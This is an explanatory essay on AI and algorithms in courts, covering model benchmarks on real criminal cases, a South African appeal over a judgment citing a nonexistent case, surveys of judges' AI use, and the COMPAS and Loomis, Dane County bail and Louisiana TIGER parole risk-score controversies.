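Newer tests use real cases. For *JusticeAxis*, Tu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected 256 criminal cases from 18 countries, with recordings, images and documents. For each case, lawyers wrote up the court's actual judgment and two bad alternatives. One applied the statute without regard to the circumstances, and the other relied on grounds the law did not support. The researchers then checked which of the three each model's decision most resembled in type of outcome and length of any sentence.

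On the 128 cases set aside for evaluation, GPT-5.6 came closest to the court's judgment 93.75% of the time. Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 90.6% and Claude Sonnet 5 84.4%, while the three open-weight models, which anyone can download, scored between 34% and 66%. When they missed, commercial models tended to be too rigid, and open-weight models tended to rely on unsupported grounds. The commercial models' rigidity fits the picture of AI as a formalist, but for GPT-5.6 the evidence is only eight misses, seven of them rigid.

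We would expect much lower scores if machines could not weigh circumstances. GPT-5.6 matched the exact sentence in 85% of cases, which is surprisingly high given how much sentences for similar crimes vary. A possible explanation is that some of the outcomes may have been in the models' training data, since the cases were concluded and their recordings were public, although Tu and colleagues changed the participants' names. Posner and Saran used invented cases partly to avoid this problem. They checked whether GPT-5 recognised the accident materials, and it wrongly attributed them to the legal scholar Cass Sunstein.

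Agreement with the recorded judgment is also a limited measure of quality, because a model that reproduced a court's overly harsh sentence would get a perfect score.

Invented cases avoid some of these problems by leaving out much of what a trial judge does. Parker's judges took over from a colleague who had already found the facts, and the war-crimes judges received a statement of agreed facts. Both experiments therefore tested how the judges and the models applied law to settled facts, which is closer to legal research than readers might expect of "judging". Neither included a witness, so neither tested relational judgment. In the dispute over the landlord's floor, by contrast, a judge might spend most of the hearing working out whether the boards were already damaged when the tenant moved in, and whose account to believe.

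The judges also faced no accountability, which probably put them at a disadvantage. They had 50 minutes for the accident case, without clerks or colleagues to catch a misread address. No higher court would review their rulings, and no real plaintiff would lose $500,000 because of them. In court, a judge who knew that her opinion would be published and perhaps appealed might check which state Parker lived in and be more reluctant to depart from a clear rule. The 52% may therefore reflect how federal judges work quickly on an imaginary case more than how they rule in court.

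## Court judgments written with AI

In the experiments, judges and language models worked separately. A judge in a real court can ask a model to research a point or write a draft, and the parties see only the signed judgment. Milo describes a July 2026 South African ruling on two children's schooling as the common-law world's leading discussion of what happens if a judge lets AI make the decision.

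### The school dispute

A Johannesburg couple divorced in 2019. Their settlement, which a court made binding, required the father to pay for private schooling for their son and daughter. He stopped paying in March 2025, and the school later ended the children's enrolment. In November he asked the High Court for an urgent order moving them to a cheaper public school, where they would have lessons in Afrikaans for the first time. He owed the private school about 277,000 rand. Two years earlier, he had planned a five-day trip to Europe with the children, with business-class flights priced at more than twice that amount.

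An acting judge, a lawyer who serves as a judge temporarily, refused the father's request and ordered that the children stay at the private school. South African law normally suspends an order while the loser tries to appeal. In March 2026 the acting judge lifted the suspension, which the law allows only in exceptional circumstances, and the father appealed against that second ruling.

Shortly before the hearing, his lawyers gave the three appeal judges a list of 11 errors in the ruling. The table in the published judgment has 12 rows. Eight concern real cases with a wrong or conflicting reference, and three concern quotations that came at least partly from somewhere else. The last concerns *Lubbe v Volkswagon SA*, a nonexistent case that the acting judge cited in five paragraphs. He had also credited some of the incorrect references to the mother's junior lawyer, but both sides agreed that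 she had not supplied them.

In *FJL v TGO*, Wright (2026) dismissed the appeal in a few pages, and one colleague agreed. He thought the order was correct and saw no need to "enter the lists about AI". The third judge, Ingrid Opperman, agreed with the result but wrote a much longer judgment because she thought the errors mattered for both the father and the acting judge.

Opperman considered AI the most plausible explanation, certainly for *Lubbe*, but made no finding that anyone had used it. The acting judge had not yet had a chance to explain himself, and she thought it would be improper to ask him in private. Another reason for caution is that people also get references wrong. Opperman, for example, dated a real case, *Incubeta Holdings v Ellis*, to 2014 in one place and 2024 in another. Some of the acting judge's errors could be similar slips, but a slip is unlikely to explain an invented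 case cited five times.

### The right to a hearing before a court

Section 34 of South Africa's Constitution gives everyone the right to have a legal dispute decided "by the application of law" in a fair public hearing before a court. Opperman reasoned that a judge who relies on invented cases is not applying law. "Names of non-existent cases are not law," she wrote, because other people must be able to find an authority and check it. She therefore decided the question again using real authorities, and let the order stand. She found the circumstances exceptional because the father had created the crisis himself by stopping payment and leaving the children without a school shortly before the new school year.

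She also wrote that if she had been able to conclude that "the true decision maker was a machine" rather than the acting judge, she would not have hesitated to find that this infringed the father's right to be heard by a court. She did not reach that conclusion, so her statement does not bind later courts.

*The right to a human judge*, an article by Webber Wentzel, the law firm where Milo is a partner, supports Opperman's view with two arguments. The Constitution says that a suitably qualified "woman or man" may become a judicial officer, and it requires that person to take an oath. This is like Evans's argument about the word "arbitrator" and has the same weakness, because nobody drafting a constitution in the 1990s was considering whether a language model could be a judge.

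Webber Wentzel's other argument seems better. South Africa's Constitutional Court held in *Vodacom v Makate* (2025) that a fair hearing includes a duty of proper consideration. As the firm acknowledges, that case was about a court that had overlooked material, not one that had taken its reasoning from elsewhere. But a judge who signs a text without thinking about the issues has not considered them, whether a person or an AI wrote the text.

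India's Supreme Court had adopted a stricter rule four weeks earlier, in *Pooja Ramesh Singh v Jammu and Kashmir Bank*. It held that a decision based on fake AI-generated precedents "is no decision in the eyes of the law", even if the fake material did not affect the outcome. This rule would give judges a strong incentive to check their sources. But in the Johannesburg case, it would have cancelled the order and helped the father, who had caused the crisis, at the expense of the blameless mother and children. Lawyers for both sides accepted that the errors did not make the order void, so the Johannesburg court did not have to choose between the two approaches.

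### Who disciplines an acting judge

Opperman thought the errors amounted to a *prima facie* case of professional misconduct, meaning enough to require an answer, but it was less clear who should hear the case. South Africa's Judicial Service Commission has the legal power to deal with complaints against judges, including acting judges. But it plays no part in appointing acting judges, and the constitutional procedure for removing a judge applies only to permanent ones. The easy response is not to reappoint the person, but that puts no finding on record and lets a lawyer who may have done something seriously wrong go back to advising clients.

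Opperman decided to send her judgment to the Legal Practice Council, which regulates lawyers, because an acting judge remains an enrolled lawyer. She described her remarks as "observations to be investigated". The acting judge was clearly responsible for the ruling, having put their name to it, but Opperman took more than a dozen paragraphs to work out which body the acting judge should answer to.

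### How American federal judges use AI

Opperman found no reported cases from Britain, Canada, Australia or the United States in which a judge had let AI determine the outcome. But judges rarely describe how they prepared a judgment, so reported cases are a poor guide to their use of AI. Judges may say more in a confidential survey.

For *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts*, Jaitley, Linna and colleagues (2026) emailed a short questionnaire in December 2025 to 502 judges, chosen at random from a list of 1,738 serving on U.S. federal trial, appeal and bankruptcy courts. They received 112 replies, a response rate of 22.3%. Just over 60% of those who replied had used at least one of 12 listed AI tools in their work, but only 22.4% used one weekly or daily. The most common use was legal research (30%), followed by document review (15.5%).

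With so few replies, chance alone could move the 60% figure by about nine percentage points. Judges with strong opinions about AI may also have been more or less likely than others to reply. The wording of the questions also affected the answers. When asked what they used AI for, 51% of judges ticked "I don't use AI in my work", although only 38% had said that they never used any of the tools. Fifteen judges contradicted themselves on this point.

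Few judges said they used AI for the work that worried Opperman. Two of the 110 who answered the question used it to draft documents filed in cases, such as orders and opinions. Five used it to "inform decisions" and two to "make decisions". The two who answered "make decisions" were not asked what they meant, and it could have been anything from a scheduling order to a verdict.

Jaitley and colleagues also asked about the rules judges set for their staff:

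| Policy on AI use by staff | Share of 108 judges |
|---|---|
| Permitted and encouraged | 7.4% |
| Permitted | 25.9% |
| Discouraged but not formally prohibited | 17.6% |
| Formally prohibited | 20.4% |
| No official policy | 24.1% |
| No staff | 4.6% |

These answers make judges look more divided than they are. One judge who encourages AI has a firm policy against using it to write orders or opinions, while one who formally prohibits it lets clerks use it for legal research. A third, who permits it, wrote that "we specifically do not allow AI to reason or write for us". In many of the comments, judges similarly allow AI for research if somebody checks the results, but not for writing rulings.

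### A clerk's draft and a machine's draft

Judges who would never let AI write an opinion may still let a law clerk, usually a recent graduate, write the first draft. Milo compares his work on Reynolds's arbitration award with a clerk's. The award survived partly because the parties had agreed that Reynolds could use an assistant, but parties in court may never learn that a judge used AI. A judge can still direct a language model as Reynolds directed Milo, by deciding the issues before asking for a draft. Xavier Rodriguez, a federal trial judge in Texas and one of the survey's authors, sometimes has AI draft a ruling in an area of law he knows well, but only after he has made his decision.

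A clerk's draft is easier to trust, though, because a judge can normally assume that the clerk has read the cases it cites. The judge can then concentrate on whether the argument is right. A judge who reads a model's draft the same way may miss the most serious errors because, as Webber Wentzel notes, AI fabrications look like law. A judge in the survey described a clerk who finished a memo and then asked an AI tool for one on the same question out of curiosity. Ten of the 11 cases in the AI's version were fake. The judge did not know which tool the clerk had used, and products that search a database of real cases should do much better.

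A judge can also ask a clerk why the draft leaves out the tenant's best argument, and the clerk may remember considering it and explain what was wrong with it. A model asked the same question generates new text that may not describe how it produced the draft. A clerk can also be fired, and one judge in the survey treats citing invented cases as a firing offence.

These differences matter less if the clerk uses a model too. Two federal judges acknowledged in 2025 that their staff had used AI to help draft orders that contained errors, according to the news site PYMNTS. One of them, Henry Wingate of Mississippi, had temporarily blocked a state ban on diversity programmes. The Volokh Conspiracy's *"Federal Judge's Order" "Lists Incorrect Parties," Includes "Wrong Quotes" and Nonexistent Cases* (2025) reproduces a news report that his order named plaintiffs who were not in the lawsuit and misquoted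 the state law. A judge who thinks a clerk wrote a draft may check it less carefully than one written by a machine. Several judges in the survey didn't know whether their staff used AI.

Better tools will probably make invented cases rare, and a model's draft may then need no more checking than a clerk's. The judge would still have to make the decision, and a judge who signs a draft without reading it fails in that duty whether a clerk or a chatbot wrote it.

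### Reasons that did not produce the decision

Judges in many countries have to give reasons for their decisions. The losing side can then see why it lost, and a higher court can check for mistakes. Giving reasons also restrains judges, partly because it is hard to write them for a result that the law does not support. South Africa's Constitutional Court has called the practice "a discipline which curbs arbitrary judicial decisions".

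A language model can remove the difficulty. Suppose the judge in the dispute over the landlord's floor dislikes the landlord and tells a chatbot to write a judgment for the tenant. The chatbot writes an explanation, citing real cases, of why a worn floor in a damp flat is still in "reasonable condition". An appeal court might find nothing wrong with this explanation, even though it had no influence on the result and the chatbot would have written an equally fluent explanation of why the tenant should pay.

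Judges can do this without AI. In the war-crimes experiment, sympathy for the defendant seemed to affect the judges' decisions, yet none of them mentioned it in their reasons. A judge could also tell a clerk which side should win and leave the clerk to find the arguments. But a clerk who can't find a good argument may say so, while a chatbot told to write for the tenant may write the judgment anyway. The judge can reduce this risk by asking the model for the best case against the judge's provisional view before anyone drafts the judgment.

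Reasons are useful even if they did not produce the decision, because other people can test them. Opperman could see which of the acting judge's authorities were false and work out whether the order was right without them. But she could not tell whether he had thought about the father's case, and section 34 also gives the father a right to have his case considered.

Webber Wentzel thinks that right would be almost impossible to enforce. Judges' deliberations are confidential, and South African courts presume that judges keep their oath unless strong evidence shows otherwise. The father's lawyers found the errors only by checking the citations themselves. The firm cites press reports that a draft policy would require South African judges to disclose any material contribution by AI. Mawson (2026), in *AI takes the bench before the rulebook is ready*, reported in October that the judiciary had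 not yet finalised the policy.

### Suing or criticising a judge over AI

T. Matthew Phillips, a California lawyer, represented himself in his divorce in Nevada, where the family court judge, Mari Parlade, denied five of his motions together as frivolous. According to Yona's *No Can Sue*, her stated reason was that they lacked a heading required by local rules, "MEMORANDUM OF POINTS AND AUTHORITIES". Phillips said that he had included the heading, but not in capital letters. He concluded that an AI program had missed it and that Parlade had not checked the motions herself, and he sued her in federal court, alleging that she had denied him a fair tribunal.

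In *Phillips v. Parlade*, Judge Gloria Navarro dismissed Phillips's lawsuit against Judge Parlade on August 12, 2026. American judges have absolute immunity from lawsuits over their judicial acts, even malicious ones, unless they clearly lacked jurisdiction. Phillips argued that a ruling made entirely by AI is not a judicial act. Navarro disagreed, because issuing a ruling is a normal function of a judge and the dispute concerned a case before Parlade. On this approach, immunity depends on the kind of act, not on how the judge carried it out.

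Navarro did not decide whether Parlade had used AI. Berman (2026), in *Absolute Judicial Immunity Applies...*, adds that nothing in the decision suggests she did. Phillips's evidence was weak, since a tired person could also overlook a heading that was not in capitals.

Navarro's ruling does not contradict Opperman's view that a decision made by a machine is not a hearing before a court, because Navarro decided whether a judge must pay damages, while Opperman considered whether a decision should stand. A litigant in Phillips's position can still appeal, but an appeal court will usually look for legal errors in the ruling and may never learn how the judge reached it.

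Judges can also criticise one another. In February 2026 the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi reversed a ruling by Rodriguez that had struck down a Texas law against paid "vote harvesting". The law bars campaigns from paying people to seek votes in person from voters who have their ballots with them. Rodriguez had told the *Wall Street Journal* that he had used AI to help with parts of a case on Texas election law. In *La Union del Pueblo Entero versus Abbott*, Jones (2026) referred to "shoddy hypothetical analysis" and warned in a footnote that the public must not think federal judges "outsource our judgment to AI tools".

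Jones admitted that Rodriguez might not have been talking about this case, and he was hearing several challenges to the same Texas statute. She did not identify any mistake caused by AI, but readers may still connect the tools with the "shoddy" analysis because she placed the footnote there. She knew about the AI only because Rodriguez had talked about it publicly, so other judges may decide it is safer to say nothing. That would make it harder to find out how judges use these tools.

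### What the public thinks of automated courts

*Having Your Day in Robot Court* (Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia, 2022) reports two experiments in which people considered proceedings fairer with a human judge than with an AI one. This "human-AI fairness gap" narrowed when the AI judge held a hearing and when people could interpret its decision. Under some conditions, participants rated the AI proceeding at least as fair as the human one.

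The gap seemed to come mainly from doubts about whether an AI judge would reach the right result and consider the case thoroughly. Participants worried less about whether the litigant had a chance to speak or the judge understood the litigant's point of view. If that is right, part of the objection to AI judges could fade as people come to see them as more accurate. Someone who thinks judging depends heavily on a relationship between people would have expected participants to care more about the litigant being understood.

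In a much larger follow-up, *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap*, Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues (2026) showed 7,651 participants decisions about sentencing, bail and arbitration. The decisions came from a person, an algorithm, or a person who had reviewed the algorithm's recommendation and had the final say. Human review eliminated the fairness gap overall, even when the reviewer scarcely examined the recommendation. The gap closed completely among white and conservative participants, but only partly among some others.

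This result should make courts cautious about using public confidence to judge whether they are supervising AI properly. According to Opperman, a judgment must reflect the judge's considered view, but many participants were satisfied with a judge who had given the case little thought. Participants were also assessing other people's cases, and a father who has lost his own and then learns that the judge relied on a nonexistent case may be harder to reassure.

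## Risk scores in sentencing and parole

American courts were using algorithms in real criminal cases long before language models existed. The usual tool is a risk score, a statistical estimate of how likely a person is to reoffend or miss court. Probation and parole departments adopted these scores first, to plan supervision and treatment, and some judges now receive them before sentencing. Li counts sentencing among the tasks that resist automation, and risk scores automate only the forecasting part of it.

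### What a sentence has to weigh

When a 20-year-old admits to burgling a house, the judge may think he deserves a year in prison. She may also want to deter other burglars, protect the neighbours by locking him up, and get him treatment for the drug habit that led him to steal. Desert, deterrence, protection and rehabilitation are the usual purposes of a criminal sentence.

A risk score helps mainly with protecting the public, because it estimates whether the burglar will offend again. It may also help with rehabilitation if it comes with an assessment of needs such as housing or drug treatment. But it can't show what he deserves, which depends on the crime he committed. It has little bearing on deterrence, since his chance of reoffending doesn't change the example his sentence sets for others. For these reasons, Justice Ann Walsh Bradley wrote in the Wisconsin Supreme Court's *State of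 Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016) that a risk tool is "a poor fit" for deciding how long or severe a sentence should be.

The purposes can also conflict. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, a news organisation's 2016 study of the best-known risk score, found that defendants under 25 were 2.5 times as likely as middle-aged ones to score above "low", even after adjusting for earlier crimes and later offending. Yet many judges are more lenient with young defendants because they think a 20-year-old is less to blame than a 40-year-old for the same crime. In Weick's terms, a score can supply missing information about the burglar's risk but cannot settle a disagreement about how much his age excuses him.

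### How COMPAS turns answers into a score

COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions) is a Northpointe product. According to ProPublica, it uses 137 questions, which defendants answer or officials fill in from criminal records. The questions cover topics such as earlier arrests, drug use, education and work.

For each kind of risk, the software multiplies the relevant answers by fixed weights and adds up the results. According to Stanford Law School's *COMPAS PRRS II Factsheet* (2019), Northpointe set the weights for its pretrial scale using survival analysis, which models the time until an event such as a new arrest. The company then shrank the weights, which is standard because a formula usually fits new people less well than the people it was built on. Northpointe does not publish the weights.

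The sum is a raw score, which means little by itself, so the software ranks it against the scores of other offenders, called the norm group. It divides the norm group into ten equal parts and reports which part the person falls into. Northpointe's *Practitioners Guide to COMPAS* (2012) gives the cut-off points for a norm group of 7,381 people. On the general reoffending scale, a raw score of −0.5 becomes a 4, the top of the "low" band, while −0.3 becomes a 5 ("medium") and 0.3 becomes an 8 ("high").

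A score of 8 therefore means that about 70% of the norm group had lower raw scores, not that the person has an 80% chance of reoffending. An agency can choose its norm group, for example people in prison or people on probation, so the same answers may produce different scores in different places. The guide warns that if the norm group is unusually violent, a low score for violence does not necessarily mean a low risk.

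One common measure of accuracy pairs a random person who reoffended with one who did not, and counts how often the first had the higher score. Guessing would get 50%. Northpointe's guide reports results for COMPAS between 65% and 74% from several states. ProPublica got 66% on a closely related measure in Florida, so COMPAS did better than guessing but ranked about a third of the pairs wrongly.

### *State v. Loomis*

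In 2013 prosecutors in La Crosse, Wisconsin, accused Eric Loomis of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it, but pleaded guilty to fleeing an officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. The prosecutors dropped the other three charges on terms that let the judge consider them at sentencing.

A corrections officer attached a COMPAS report to the background report for the judge. Loomis scored high on all three COMPAS risk scales. The background report included a caution against using risk scores to decide whether to imprison someone or how harsh a sentence should be, but the prosecutor cited Loomis's scores as factors in choosing his sentence. The judge, Scott Horne, ruled out probation because of the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history under supervision, and risk tools that suggested he was "extremely high risk to re-offend". He sentenced Loomis to six years in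 prison and five more under supervision.

Loomis asked for a new sentencing hearing, arguing that the use of COMPAS had denied him due process, the constitutional guarantee of fair procedure. He said that he could not check the score's accuracy because the formula was a trade secret, that a score based on group data had denied him an individual sentence, and that COMPAS improperly took his sex into account.

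The Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected all three arguments. Bradley wrote that Loomis could check the 21 questions and answers in his report, such as his 12 earlier arrests, and could argue that the resulting score was wrong. This safeguard is limited, because he might have spotted a wrong number of arrests but not an unreasonable weight given to them. On the second argument, she accepted that COMPAS scores describe groups, but held that a judge who also considers other factors can still reach an individual sentence. On the third, she reasoned that men reoffend more often than women, so a tool that ignored sex would produce inaccurate scores for both.

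Her ruling limits how judges may use risk scores. They may not use a score to decide whether to imprison someone or how severe the sentence should be, or treat it as the deciding factor in whether a person can live safely in the community under supervision. They must also give reasons for the sentence that are independent of the score. They may use a score to divert low-risk offenders from prison, to help assess whether supervision would be safe, and to set its conditions.

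These rules are hard to reconcile. A judge who keeps the burglar out of prison because of his low score has used the score to decide whether to imprison him. Bradley may have meant that scores should only help defendants, but Horne had counted Loomis's high score against him when ruling out probation.

The court also ordered that any background report with a COMPAS score must warn the judge that:

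- Northpointe has kept secret how it weighs the factors and calculates the scores.
- Scores can identify groups of high-risk offenders, but not a particular high-risk individual.
- Some studies have questioned whether the scores rate too many minority offenders as high risk.
- COMPAS compares defendants with a national sample, nobody has yet validated it for Wisconsin, and such tools need constant updating.
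- Northpointe developed it for corrections officials' decisions about treatment, supervision and parole, not for sentencing.

A comment in the *Harvard Law Review*, *State v. Loomis* (2017), predicted that these warnings would change little. The warnings mention criticisms without indicating how serious they are, so a judge cannot tell whether to discount a score slightly or ignore it. Most judges also lack the knowledge to evaluate such a tool. Justice Shirley Abrahamson, who agreed with the result in *Loomis*, admitted that her court had struggled to understand COMPAS even after lengthy argument. The court had refused Northpointe's offer to submit a brief. The comment also warned of anchoring, people's tendency to start from whatever number they have seen, even a poor one. It recommended stricter measures, such as excluding tools with secret methods.

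Horne's account illustrates the problem with anchoring. He later said that without COMPAS the sentence "would have been exactly the same", and the Supreme Court accepted that he had given the score little or no weight. But he had referred to the score twice while sentencing Loomis. He may have been sincere and still mistaken, because people rarely know what they would have decided without seeing a number.

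### ProPublica's error rates and Northpointe's reply

Seven weeks before the Wisconsin ruling, ProPublica published its study of COMPAS in Broward County, Florida. The county used the scores mainly in deciding whether to release defendants before trial. Reporters matched the scores of 7,214 people with records of new charges over the next two years. They counted anyone who scored 5 or more as higher risk.

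| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Share who reoffended | 51% | 39% |
| Share of non-reoffenders rated higher risk | 45% | 23% |
| Share of reoffenders rated low risk | 28% | 48% |
| Share of those rated higher risk who reoffended | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica focused on the second and third rows. Among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have been rated higher-risk. COMPAS also underestimated the risk of white reoffenders far more often than that of Black reoffenders.

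Northpointe pointed to the last row because a judge who sees a high rating wants to know how likely the person is to reoffend, and that likelihood was about the same for both races. Other researchers similarly defended COMPAS, arguing that each score from 1 to 10 corresponded to roughly the same rate of reoffending among Black and white defendants. Critics also objected that a cut-off of 5 was too low, but *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) found a substantial gap in the error rates even with the cut-off at 8.

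*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that ProPublica's reporters had built their two-year sample in a way that left too many reoffenders in it. Correcting this lowered the overall rate of reoffending from 45.1% to 36.2%. It also changed figures like those in the last row, but it had little effect on the error rates that had caused the controversy.

### Why the two kinds of fairness conflict

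Both sides' arithmetic was correct. Chouldechova showed that when two groups reoffend at different rates, an imperfect score that is equally reliable for both must produce unequal error rates.

Her result uses four quantities. The base rate, *p*, is the share of a group who reoffend. The positive predictive value, *PPV*, is the share of flagged people who reoffend, which document reviewers call precision. The false negative rate, *FNR*, is the share of reoffenders whom the score fails to flag. The false positive rate, *FPR*, is the share of non-reoffenders whom it flags.

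In a group of *N* people, *pN* reoffend, and the score correctly flags *pN* × (1 − *FNR*) of them. Wrong flags stand in the ratio (1 − *PPV*) to *PPV* to correct ones, so multiplying the number of correct flags by (1 − *PPV*)/*PPV* gives the number of wrong ones. Dividing that by the (1 − *p*)*N* people who do not reoffend gives the false positive rate:

*FPR* = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − *PPV*)/*PPV* × (1 − *FNR*)

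In a hypothetical example, a score works equally well for two groups of 1,000 people, with a *PPV* of 0.6 and an *FNR* of 0.35 in each.

| | Base rate 0.5 | Base rate 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffenders | 500 | 400 |
| Reoffenders flagged (65%) | 325 | 260 |
| Non-reoffenders flagged | 217 | 173 |
| All non-reoffenders | 500 | 600 |
| False positive rate | 43% | 29% |

The first group contains more reoffenders, so the score flags more people in it, both correctly and wrongly. The group also has fewer non-reoffenders, so a larger share of them are wrongly flagged. A developer could lower that share from 43% to 29% without changing the *PPV*, but the score would then miss 57% of the reoffenders in the first group, compared with 35% in the second.

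Somebody therefore has to choose which kind of fairness matters more. Equal predictive value means that flagged defendants are equally likely to reoffend, whatever their race. Equal false positive rates mean that defendants who would not reoffend are equally likely to be wrongly flagged, whatever their race. Chouldechova stresses that fairness is a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one, and that the effect of a score depends on its use. A false positive may do little harm if it leads to a place on a drug programme, but it does serious harm if it leads to another year in prison. Choosing between the two kinds of fairness is a value judgment made before any judge opens the file, and a company that sells a score can end up making it by default.

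The formula applies to any method of sorting people into two groups, including a judge's hunch, so it does not show that scores are worse than unaided judges. If judges' predictions were equally reliable for both races, their false positive rates would also be unequal, but the difference would be hard to detect because judges do not record their predictions on a scale.

The formula also does not show that the base rates are accurate. ProPublica counted new charges rather than crimes. If police arrest Black people more readily for the same conduct, part of the difference between the 51% and 39% rates comes from policing. That would weaken Northpointe's defence too, because a score can predict arrests equally well for both groups but predict crime less well for one of them.

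### Virginia judges with risk scores

Virginia developed a sentencing algorithm in 2001 to help judges identify the felons least likely to reoffend, so they could receive shorter sentences, or probation or treatment instead. Bacon, in *Virginia Judges, 1; Artificial Intelligence, 0*, describes hopes that it would also reduce racial disparities. By 2023, states including Alabama, Idaho and Oregon also used some form of risk assessment at sentencing, according to Stevenson and Doleac's *Online Appendix* (2023).

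The economist Jennifer Doleac and the law professor Megan Stevenson studied how Virginia's judges used the scores. In their 2019 working paper, they reported that judges responded to the scores by giving longer sentences to defendants with higher scores and shorter sentences to those with lower scores. These changes largely offset each other. In the published version, *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (2024), they found no detectable improvement in public safety or reduction in imprisonment. According to an earlier abstract in Harvard School of Public Health's *HDSI's 5th Anniversary Keynote* (2021), Virginia had explicitly told judges that the tool was meant to reduce the prison population.

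Judges often departed from the recommendations attached to the scores, and did so systematically. Stevenson and Doleac think this suggests that the judges had objectives besides preventing crime. Leniency towards young offenders would be consistent with that. A judge who gives the 20-year-old burglar a short sentence despite his high score may have understood the forecast and decided that he deserved less punishment.

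On that reading, a reoffending rate is an incomplete measure of whether Virginia's judges sentenced well. The programme still failed to meet the state's goal of having fewer people in prison. The evidence is also weaker than a trial would provide, because Virginia did not assign scores at random.

### A randomised trial of a bail score

Researchers ran a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, but on bail decisions rather than sentencing or parole. For 30 months between 2017 and 2019, the court gave judges a score called the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) in some cases and withheld it in others. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) explains that staff numbered cases in the order they arrived, and the researchers used the numbers to decide which files would include the score. In every case the judge had a police officer's sworn account of the arrest, and sometimes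 heard from the defence about the person's job and family.

The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) uses nine factors, which cover age and criminal history but not race or sex. It estimates the risk that a person will miss court, commit a new crime or commit a new violent crime. A fixed formula then combines these estimates with local considerations to recommend either cash bail, which the person must pay to be released, or a signature bond, which requires no deposit.

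In September 2025 Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, published the latest analysis of the trial, based on interim data. The counts in their 2024 preprint give the following picture:

| | Judge did not see the PSA | Judge saw the PSA |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 943 | 948 |
| PSA recommended cash bail | 36.5% | 35.3% |
| Judge imposed cash bail | 25.2% | 25.6% |
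| Judge's decision matched the PSA | 69.9% | 75.5% |

Seeing the recommendation raised judges' agreement with it by less than six percentage points and left the use of cash bail almost unchanged. When judges and the PSA disagreed, the PSA's recommendation was harsher about 70% of the time. These results are some evidence against the concern in the *Harvard Law Review* comment that judges would find it hard to defy an algorithm, but even with a small average effect, the score may have determined bail for a few people.

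Measuring whether the judges made better decisions is harder, because nobody can observe what a person who received cash bail would have done on a signature bond. Randomisation partly solves this, because the two groups of cases should contain about the same share of people who would stay out of trouble on a signature bond. If judges who saw the score gave signature bonds to more of those people, they must have imposed unnecessary bail on fewer of them. Ben-Michael and colleagues could therefore compare the error rates of the two groups without knowing either rate.

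They found no significant difference. They also estimated what would have happened if the PSA's recommendation had replaced the judge's decision, though for this estimate the data gave only a range of possible results. The PSA alone did worse than the judges, mainly because it would have imposed cash bail on more people who did not need it. A county that cared much more about preventing crime than avoiding unnecessary bail might weigh those errors differently.

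The results may not carry over to other courts. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) reworked the Dane County data with simulated judges to see how much the measured effect depended on how strongly judges responded to the score. A court with more deferential judges could get a different result from the same software. The Dane County researchers have since run another trial in Utah, and *Triage Score* (2026) uses it to evaluate and improve the PSA. Their new method also uses the text of police affidavits, which judges read but conventional scores leave out.

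Bail is also a better fit for a forecast than sentencing. A person awaiting trial is presumed innocent, so the judge should not consider what punishment he deserves. Wisconsin law directs the judge to consider the risks of missed hearings and new crimes, along with other factors such as ties to the community. If a score adds little to bail decisions, it may add even less at sentencing, where risk is only one of several concerns. That inference is uncertain, because sentencing involves predicting further ahead, and a judge may be worse at predicting what someone will do in five years than whether he will appear in court next month.

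### Louisiana's parole cut-off

A judge in Virginia or Dane County could ignore the score. Louisiana's legislature took that choice away from its parole board in 2024. It abolished parole for nearly everyone who committed a crime after August 1 of that year, and it required most people already in prison to have a low-risk score to be considered for parole.

ProPublica's *An algorithm deemed this nearly blind 70-year-old prisoner a "moderate risk"* (2025) describes the case of Calvin Alexander, who had served more than half of a 20-year sentence for drug offences. He had learned a trade, joined a drug treatment programme and attended anger management classes, and his disciplinary record was clean leading up to his September hearing. But the state's algorithm rated him a moderate risk, so he could no longer go before the parole board.

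The algorithm is called TIGER, for Targeted Interventions to Greater Enhance Re-entry. One of its creators told ProPublica that it was supposed to help prison officials choose classes and counselling, not keep people locked up. The score is based on facts that a prisoner cannot change, such as his criminal history, and leaves out his efforts to reform. That may be reasonable in a tool for planning treatment on arrival, but when the score is used to decide release, nothing Alexander did in prison could have helped him, and prisoners lose one of the incentives that parole gives them to behave well.

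TIGER has also helped people. In 2021 Louisiana State University, where researchers were working on further versions of such algorithms, described Theortric Givens, who left Angola prison after 44 years partly because of a low-risk score. He later opened a woodworking business. The 2024 law still lets a parole board treat a low score as one more reason to release someone like Givens, but it stops the board from setting aside a moderate score when a prisoner has plainly changed.

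A fixed cut-off treats prisoners with the same score alike, whereas a board can be swayed by a good performance at a hearing. But consistency has little value if the score leaves out the most relevant facts. The state will also struggle to discover its mistakes, because a prisoner whom TIGER wrongly rates as dangerous stays in prison, where he cannot prove the rating wrong.

The law also makes it harder to hold anyone responsible. A board member who refuses parole has to consider the prisoner and vote, but no board member decided Alexander's case, and the legislators who chose the cut-off had never heard of him. Seven criminal justice experts told ProPublica that no other state used risk scores to automatically bar large parts of its prison population from parole. ProPublica later reported that the number of parole hearings under Governor Jeff Landry, who pushed for the law, had fallen to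 its lowest in at least a decade.

### Language models that propose sentences

Unlike COMPAS, a language model can read a whole case file and propose a sentence. In Tu and colleagues' test, GPT-5.6 usually matched the court's exact sentence, though perhaps partly from memory. The judge in the burglary case could ask such a model to consider the harm to the victims and the burglar's age, drug habit and record, and receive a proposed sentence in months, with reasons.

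A proposed sentence could cover desert and deterrence as well as risk, which would seem to fix the poor fit that Bradley identified. But it would also set how much risk counts against everything else, a decision that a COMPAS score leaves to the judge. If the model learned that weighting from past sentences, it may repeat whatever balance earlier judges struck, including any unjustified differences between Black and white defendants. Anchoring is also likely to be stronger, because a judge can adopt "14 months" directly but has to work out what a 7 on a risk scale means for the sentence.

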